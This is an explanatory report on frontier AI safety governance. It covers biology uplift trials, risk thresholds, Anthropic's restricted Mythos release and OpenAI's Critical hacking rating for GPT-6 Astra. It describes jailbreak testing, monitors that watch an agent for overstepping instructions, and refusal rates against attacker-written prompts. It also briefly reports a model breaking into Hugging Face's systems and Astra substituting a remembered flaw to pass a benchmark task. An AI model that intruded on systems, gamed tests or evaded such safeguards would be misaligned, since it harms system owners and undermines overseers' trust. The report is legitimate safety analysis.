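OpenAI's trial tested ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. People with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes, one with the agent and one with only ordinary internet resources. On one topic the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without, and on the other it was 36.9% with and 37.8% without. Each of the four groups had between 33 and 48 people, enough to detect only a large effect. Because the safeguards were on, the result is some evidence that they worked, but little evidence of how capable the underlying model was.

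Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying one out in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. The model made no visible difference, partly because everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic then helped fund a much larger study.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models running without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that stand in for the skills a weapon maker would need. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the graders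 did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

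Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish. Pooling uses more of the data, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

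Both results are consistent with a modest benefit from AI, and neither rules out a large one. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### From a limit on deaths to a capability threshold

The companies tested for skills, although what they care about is how many people might die. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give a reason for this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and their argument underlies much of the later discussion. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but not yet reliable enough to base decisions on. They therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to work out a capability threshold, and rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding what to do.

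Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose that novices make 10 serious attempts at a biological attack each year, that each success kills 10,000 people, and that society will accept at most 20 added deaths a year from a new model. The added deaths equal

10 attempts × 10,000 deaths × the rise in the chance of success.

For the total to stay at 20, the chance of success can rise by no more than 20 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points.

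No feasible trial could detect a rise that small. If novices without AI succeed once in 10,000 attempts (0.01%), the model may raise their chance to 0.03%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a trial would need about 78,000 people in each group, roughly a thousand times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If novices already succeed 1% of the time, detecting the same rise of 0.02 percentage points would take about 3.9 million in each group. Researchers also could not let participants try to make a real biological weapon.

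Koessler and colleagues' method avoids this problem by using a risk model, a map of the steps that lead to harm. In the example, going from 0.01% to 0.03% triples the chance of success. Suppose that most novices fail at one difficult step, which 10% of them pass without AI, and that the AI model helps only with that step. Their overall chance of success would triple if 30% passed it. The company can then set its capability threshold at an increase in the pass rate from 10% to 30%, which a trial with about 60 people in each group could detect.

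The test is feasible only because it assumes values for much of what is uncertain. If novices succeed 1% of the time without AI, the same limit of 20 deaths allows the pass rate at the difficult step to rise only from 10% to 10.2%, and the trial would again need more than 350,000 people per group. Nobody knows the real success rate or how many people will try. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also produce artificially low estimates to stay under a risk threshold. For these reasons, they want such thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

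Anthropic seems to have done part of this exercise. It took its limits of 2.8 and 5 times from a "threat analysis" and used a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in a test translates into the real world. But the system card does not give the number of deaths or the probability of an attack that the limits correspond to, so outsiders cannot check whether 2.8 is the right limit.

Later work has mostly built on the proposal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the advice to start with a small number of scenarios, and adds that a risk threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. The threshold used for Opus 4 would probably not have met that standard. One evaluator could have cleared the model because 2.53 is less than 2.8, while another could have refused because the groups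 were so small.

Hong and colleagues argue that trials like theirs can provide evidence for a debate that has relied mainly on theoretical projections. Their upper estimate of 2.62 times is a little below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. However, they warn against treating their result as a worst case. The tasks were simplified, the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and newer models may be better.

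### What the rule costs when it is wrong

If Opus 4 was actually below the threshold, the drawbacks of Anthropic's caution were some extra computing, a good deal of security work and some blocked questions from legitimate scientists. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate and expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

OpenAI published more about its errors. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. That share could well be higher in ordinary use, since nearly everyone who asks about biology has a good reason. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to miss less dangerous content.

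These drawbacks grow as companies extend the filters to more models and topics. In September 2025, Anthropic was applying its biology classifiers only to the Opus 4 family. By 2026, Mowshowitz was complaining in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions made Claude Fable 5 switch users to an older model. A student can put up with that, but slowing down vaccine researchers would be a real loss.

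Leaving out a filter that was needed is harder to correct than adding one that wasn't. A company can loosen a filter in a day, but it can't take back instructions that somebody has already used. Hong and colleagues published their results nine months after Opus 4 came out, and those results did not settle the question. Had Anthropic waited for proof of danger, the model would have been available throughout that time without the stronger filters. The rule is therefore worthwhile when the precaution is a filter on a narrow subject.

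Acting as a precaution is less attractive to a company when the required response is drastic. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at its Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A company that halted over a false alarm could lose its position in the market, so it has a strong reason to decide that its doubts are not serious enough to require a halt.

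### What would justify lifting a restriction

Anthropic said at launch that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The most convincing evidence would be a laboratory trial in which even the top of the result's uncertainty range fell below the company's limit. Participants would have to be skilled at using the model and test it without safeguards.

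Such a trial would be large but not impossible. Hong and colleagues found a success rate of 6.6% without AI and estimated an uplift of 1.4 times. If both figures are right, a trial would need about 400 people in each group, about five times as many as theirs, to have an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 2.8 times. Time is the bigger obstacle, since models advance faster than such studies can finish.

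If the world became safer, for instance through better defences against disease, that would also be a good argument for lifting restrictions under a risk threshold, since fewer deaths per attack would make a more capable model acceptable. It would make no difference under a capability threshold until the company rewrote the threshold. It also makes no difference that rival models offer the same assistance, because both companies measure uplift against the tools of a fixed past year.

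Both companies have turned to lifting restrictions for particular users. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some of its classifiers. When it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was building a programme to give approved customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers on sensitive biology, while still blocking help with weapons. These exemptions require evidence about the user, which a company can collect in weeks, and do not change the model's rating.

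### Biology ratings since 2025

Both companies have continued to treat their leading models as having reached the lower threshold. OpenAI treated its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking as High for biology on the same basis as ChatGPT agent, and did so again with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached its threshold for non-novel weapons.

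In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Sixteen months earlier, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out this ability in its most capable model at the time.

The doubt is now about whether models cross the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". In 2025, the higher threshold concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and under that wording Anthropic might have struggled to rule out that the models had crossed it. The current wording is harder to meet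 because it requires a model to stand in for rare experts.

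## Claude Mythos: release to selected organisations only

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to offer it to the public, mainly because it was so good at hacking. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the release or set up the project.

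### Who got access, and on what terms

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations could use the model on their own code and on open-source software. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, such as searching code for flaws, testing finished programs and simulating attacks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

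Anthropic monitored its partners' use of Mythos Preview for signs of misuse but did not block anything its cyber monitors flagged. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that blocking would have hindered trusted defenders. The main safeguard against hacking was the choice of partners. In a model for general release, the company planned to block most work on exploits (methods of attacking through a flaw) and work with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing computer worms.

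In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

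### The evidence for withholding the model

Before the announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic reported some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

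Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, so Anthropic tested exploitation separately. It gave models a set of known crashes in Firefox 147 and asked for a working attack. When Anthropic first tried this, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts. But the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the figure does not measure the chance of breaking into a real user's computer.

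In outside testing, an early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, which no other model had done. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. It did not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. These results were a lower bound on its abilities, since it kept doing better as testers let it work for longer. By late May, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks.

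### What the partners found

Mozilla used an early version of the model to find vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed 271 of them in Firefox 150. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks the 271 flaws down into 180 of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. High severity means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Such a flaw is not necessarily enough for an attack, because attackers usually have to combine several to get through Firefox's layers of defence. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test whether a flaw is enough.

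The rise from 22 to 271 also overstates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla had in the meantime built software to run models across the Firefox code, test each suspected flaw and discard those it couldn't reproduce. Mozilla credits both this software and the better models for the increase. It saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

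Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the partners have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Outsiders can't yet check most of the total, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

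Anthropic reported that, in its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model found 6,202 suspected vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical severity. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical severity.

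### Judgement instead of a threshold

Version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement. Like version 3.4, it has four thresholds, none of them for hacking. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed Mythos Preview against the four thresholds and judged catastrophic risk to be low. The policy would therefore apparently have allowed a general release with the usual biology filters, though it also left Anthropic free to be more cautious.

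Hacking falls outside the thresholds partly because the policy focuses on the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. A wave of cyberattacks could cost billions of dollars without reaching that level. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, which covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. This framework includes two levels of hacking ability. A model at the lower level gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people to complete large operations. At the higher level, it can run operations entirely on its own and develop new methods.

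In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5, a successor at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, at the lower level. The company again went further than its classification required by adding blocks on hacking requests in the public version, a choice that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes to the strong test results.

A threshold fixed in advance covers only the dangers that its drafters considered important enough at the time. Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic published a system card for but did not offer for general sale. Anthropic restricted it because of its hacking ability, a danger that the company's main policy had left out. Anthropic can fairly reply that it kept the policy narrow on purpose and acted responsibly without a rule forcing it to. But it had not told outsiders what level of hacking ability should begin or end the restriction. It said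 it needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and only Anthropic could decide when it had them.

Restricted release also made it harder to apply the rule that Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis for a much more capable model. Anthropic published one on 7 April, but a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, argues that this was too late because partners already had the model. Anthropic's announcement confirms that many partners had been using it for several weeks. The rule on timing doesn't specify whether access for selected partners counts as public deployment, so the complaint is reasonable but not conclusive.

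### Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for vetted users

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model as two products. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for Glasswing partners. Those partners could switch from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 at less than half the price.

Fable 5 checks for hacking in two stages. A detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When the safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead, and the user is told. Other classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions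 triggered a switch to the older model.

Anthropic tested the safeguards against hacking on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the measured steps towards a full exploit, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, though only after 27 turns on average. Separately, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round the safeguards) and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class, including from business customers, for 30 days to help detect new attacks.

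A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It then called its new safeguards "robust enough". Anthropic had been working on them for months and may have finished, but without a published standard nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had lowered its requirements. It admitted that it had made the filters too broad in order to release the model quickly, which meant blocking more questions from legitimate users.

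The split lets Anthropic decide which filters to remove for which users. It planned to offer some biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that wider access to Mythos 5 had no clear timeline, and that OpenAI also reserved unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models for vetted users. A US government order soon interrupted access to both of Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations and also limited its successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted organisations. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access.

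### Time to repair software

The best argument for selective access is that defenders need time. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision to restrict Mythos with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early text model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI was worried about effects it could not predict, whereas the danger from Mythos was specific. A general release would have let anyone with a credit card obtain previously unknown ways to attack nearly all the world's software.

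Mozilla is optimistic about the longer term. Attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed. If a model can find every kind of flaw that people can, defenders can find them too, and Mozilla argues that the number of flaws is finite. It acknowledges that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, which would weaken the argument.

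The main obstacle is now repairing flaws rather than finding them. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity open-source bugs that Anthropic estimated it had reported. Another 827 were confirmed but not yet reported, so Anthropic knew of nearly 1,300 serious flaws without a known repair. Anthropic noted that it was still early in the usual 90-day repair period and that it had probably missed some fixes. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a similarly low count of 97 fixes for 1,596 reported vulnerabilities.

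Companies repairing their own code were much faster. They used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The head start therefore helped organisations with paid engineers most.

Users also need time to install a fix once it exists. In one of Anthropic's tests, reported by Axios, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. If attackers had the same model, anyone slow to update would be exposed almost immediately, which strengthens the case for withholding it.

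### Objections to selective access

Anthropic, a private company, decided who would be protected first. Most of the launch partners were large American companies, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic argues that repairs to widely used software protect everyone who uses it, including those without access to Mythos. That is a good reason to start with the makers of shared software, but it doesn't help an organisation whose own specialised software needs checking. In June, Anthropic brought in more sectors and countries, and it has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access at the time.

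Calling a product too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Anthropic was exaggerating a fairly normal advance. Mozilla's 271 repairs are strong evidence that the model's ability was real, even though Mozilla was working with Anthropic and Mozilla's own software contributed to the result. The repairs don't show that withholding the model was necessary, since a model can be very useful to defenders without making attacks much easier. The exploitation tests are better evidence that it was necessary, but Anthropic ran many of them itself.

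Rivals may make the restriction pointless. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on its hacking tests. But in Anthropic's ExploitBench results, GPT-5.5 completed 34% of the steps and Mythos Preview completed 69%. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

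Anthropic answers that Glasswing was only meant to give defenders a head start. That is a good answer for defenders who can use the time, as Mozilla did. Volunteer projects that already have more reports than they can handle would probably benefit more from extra people to review and write patches than from a longer delay. Anthropic has started to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

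## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Unlike Anthropic, which had withheld Claude Mythos Preview without a hacking threshold in its main policy, OpenAI had a written threshold. Its framework called for a halt in development until it had worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI paused only part of the work, for several weeks. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to selected users and released the rest of the model broadly.

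### What High and Critical require

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. For hacking, each level has two qualifying abilities, and a model needs only one of them to reach that level.

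| Level | The model can | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model during development. Have safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws and build working exploits, without human help, in many hardened systems that matter in the real world; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard. |

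The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are weaker than they look, because OpenAI's safeguards only have to be stronger than those of the least careful developer, and once a dangerous model is widely available, another adds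 little to the overall risk. OpenAI did not announce such a change for Astra.

### The unfinished rewrite

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting it in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published, and OpenAI used that version's definition of Critical to judge Astra.

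In May 2026, OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The delay in updating the framework matters because the 2025 version describes in some detail the controls a High model needs but leaves those for a Critical model to be specified later. OpenAI therefore had to decide on safeguards for a Critical model while one was nearly finished and waiting for release.

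### From High to Critical in seven months

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though any new model might be High, according to Coulton's Bloomberg news brief *OpenAI* (2025). A month later, chief executive Sam Altman announced that upcoming versions of the coding model Codex would be the first to reach High for hacking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reported that the company would start with restrictions to stop people using them for cybercrime. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking.

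On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company came to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI isolated the model's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened security around its weights. The company also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, and paused any work with the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

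This was less than the halt described in the framework. OpenAI could argue that the halt applies only once a model has definitely reached Critical, or that it had already specified adequate safeguards for the work it continued. But the company treats models as High for biology when it can't rule that level out, and the framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical. Without a published Critical standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule.

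OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's concern to early evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which a different OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

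On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model to the public 27 days after its first warning.

### Why a perfect score was not enough

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Anthropic had used for its Mythos models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100%, even when the model used the least reasoning effort tested. In June, Anthropic reported 78% for Mythos 5 without safeguards, though the two companies ran the benchmark separately.

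Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in its training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The scoring counted this as a full success, although the model had not done what the task was meant to measure.

Even without contamination, ExploitBench could not have shown that Astra was Critical. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that repairs it, so the benchmark does not test whether it can find flaws by itself. All 41 flaws are in one component of one browser, whereas the Critical definition refers to many systems. A score of 100% also doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the hardest task requires.

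OpenAI therefore built a similar test from 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all made public after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra fully exploited far more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous top model, while producing much less text. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Those two discoveries are better evidence than the score, because Astra could not have memorised them, but the test still covered only one program.

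Other benchmarks left more room to measure progress. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitGym's 869 challenges include flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and it gives no credit for partial progress. On a new internal test of software similar to what OpenAI uses in its systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in this test were previously unknown, which makes the test more relevant to the Critical definition than ExploitBench is.

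### The evidence for each condition

OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra met, but the company's summary of its finding closely follows the condition about unknown flaws in many hardened systems.

The best evidence for that condition comes from tests supervised by OpenAI's security experts. The experts gave Astra the source code of widely used, well-defended software, along with ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (AI agents working under it). They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

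Astra took 29 hours to break through a browser's defences and run commands on the computer underneath. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to complete control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the affected developers and withheld the names of the products because many users may not yet have installed the fixes.

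These tests establish that Astra could defeat at least two strong targets with almost no human help. They are weaker evidence that it could do the same to "many" critical systems, a word the framework does not define. OpenAI sets indicative scores for its Critical biology tests but reports none for hacking, so the rating depended on the company's overall judgement.

There is less evidence that Astra meets the second condition, which is about planning and carrying out a new kind of attack. Most of the published evidence comes from Irregular, an outside security laboratory that tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra completed nine of ten long offensive tasks at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%. These results show that Astra can sustain a long operation, but not that it can invent a new strategy and use it against a hardened target.

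Irregular also ran 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which supports the claim that it can hack many kinds of system. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser and operating system tests. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's tests also ran without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. On the published evidence, Astra probably met the condition about unknown flaws, but the evidence that it met the other condition remains weak. Since either condition was sufficient, the Critical rating seems reasonable.

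### Who could use Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI planned its safeguards around three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system costing billions of dollars. Because people can divide an attack into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several conversations or accounts, OpenAI based its restrictions on who the user is as well as what the user asks.

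| Users | Access to hacking functions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems. OpenAI blocks the creation of exploits and large-scale searches for flaws. |
| Accounts judged higher risk | A stricter version of the model, which refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. Monitors take more of the account's activity into consideration, and OpenAI can suspend or ban the user. |
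| Early testers | Advanced security work from launch, for a small group. |
| Verified defenders, through Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, confirming that they are exploitable, repairing them and simulating attacks with authorisation. OpenAI planned to widen this access in phases after the early tests. |

Daybreak Blue is a level of access for vetted organisations and individuals. Individuals must verify their identity and turn on extra account security, because a thief who took over a trusted account would gain its privileges. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

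Astra completes far more security tasks with Daybreak Blue than under ordinary access. In OpenAI's tests, completion rose from 2.4% to 92% for tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems. With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task in finding, analysing and repairing flaws. In a separate test of hacking requests beyond the programme's intended scope, it fully completed only 3.5%, so verified defenders don't get an unrestricted model.

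OpenAI's approach is closer to Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than to the restricted release of Mythos Preview. It lets ordinary users benefit from Astra's other abilities but makes public safety depend much more on the filters.

OpenAI applied the Critical safeguards to Astra rather than to the whole GPT-6 family. On 22 September, it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for hacking and gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6.

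OpenAI also restricted its own employees' use of the model. The *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of the model's saved versions and a behaviour test the model had to pass before internal use. Such safeguards matter before release because a Critical model could do damage while it is still in development, either because someone steals it or because it attacks a system on its own.

### Refusals and blocked work

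Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other AI models write prompts to get past earlier GPT models' refusals, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither figure measures how often the models refuse such requests in ordinary use. To better represent future attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to train Astra.

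The improvement is substantial, but a refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a persistent attacker by itself. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts works is then

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 41% chance per attempt, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker usually needs many useful answers rather than one, but the calculation still shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone.

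The 91.5% and 59% figures are for the models without their surrounding safeguards. In the released product, two-stage monitors like those on ChatGPT agent cover hacking as well as biology and can block an answer. Another system checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. It runs while the agent is working, so some harm can occur before it intervenes.

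These layers also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned at the outset that they would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that false alarms could affect long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue, but the task stops for developers who use Astra through their own software.

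Independent security researchers probably lose the most from the restrictions. Without Daybreak Blue, they may get help in finding a flaw but will rarely get Astra to demonstrate that an attacker could use it. Project Glasswing had already shown that some maintainers receive more reports than they can handle. A working demonstration helps them decide which flaws to repair first, so blocking demonstrations protects the public from attackers but also slows defensive work. Daybreak Blue reduces this delay for people who pass the checks, so OpenAI's plan to expand the programme is important to its defence of the restrictions.

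### OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, judged its own safeguards adequate, and stood to earn money from the release. Many passengers would distrust an aircraft manufacturer that certified its own aircraft under the same conflict of interest.

The objection is weaker against the rating than against the decision to release. A company that wanted to avoid restrictions would have kept Astra at High, and it could have reasonably defended that rating by citing Irregular's failure to find a successful attack on fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose Critical, and although it may have gained some publicity from announcing such a powerful model, it also accepted a delay and a more expensive monitoring system.

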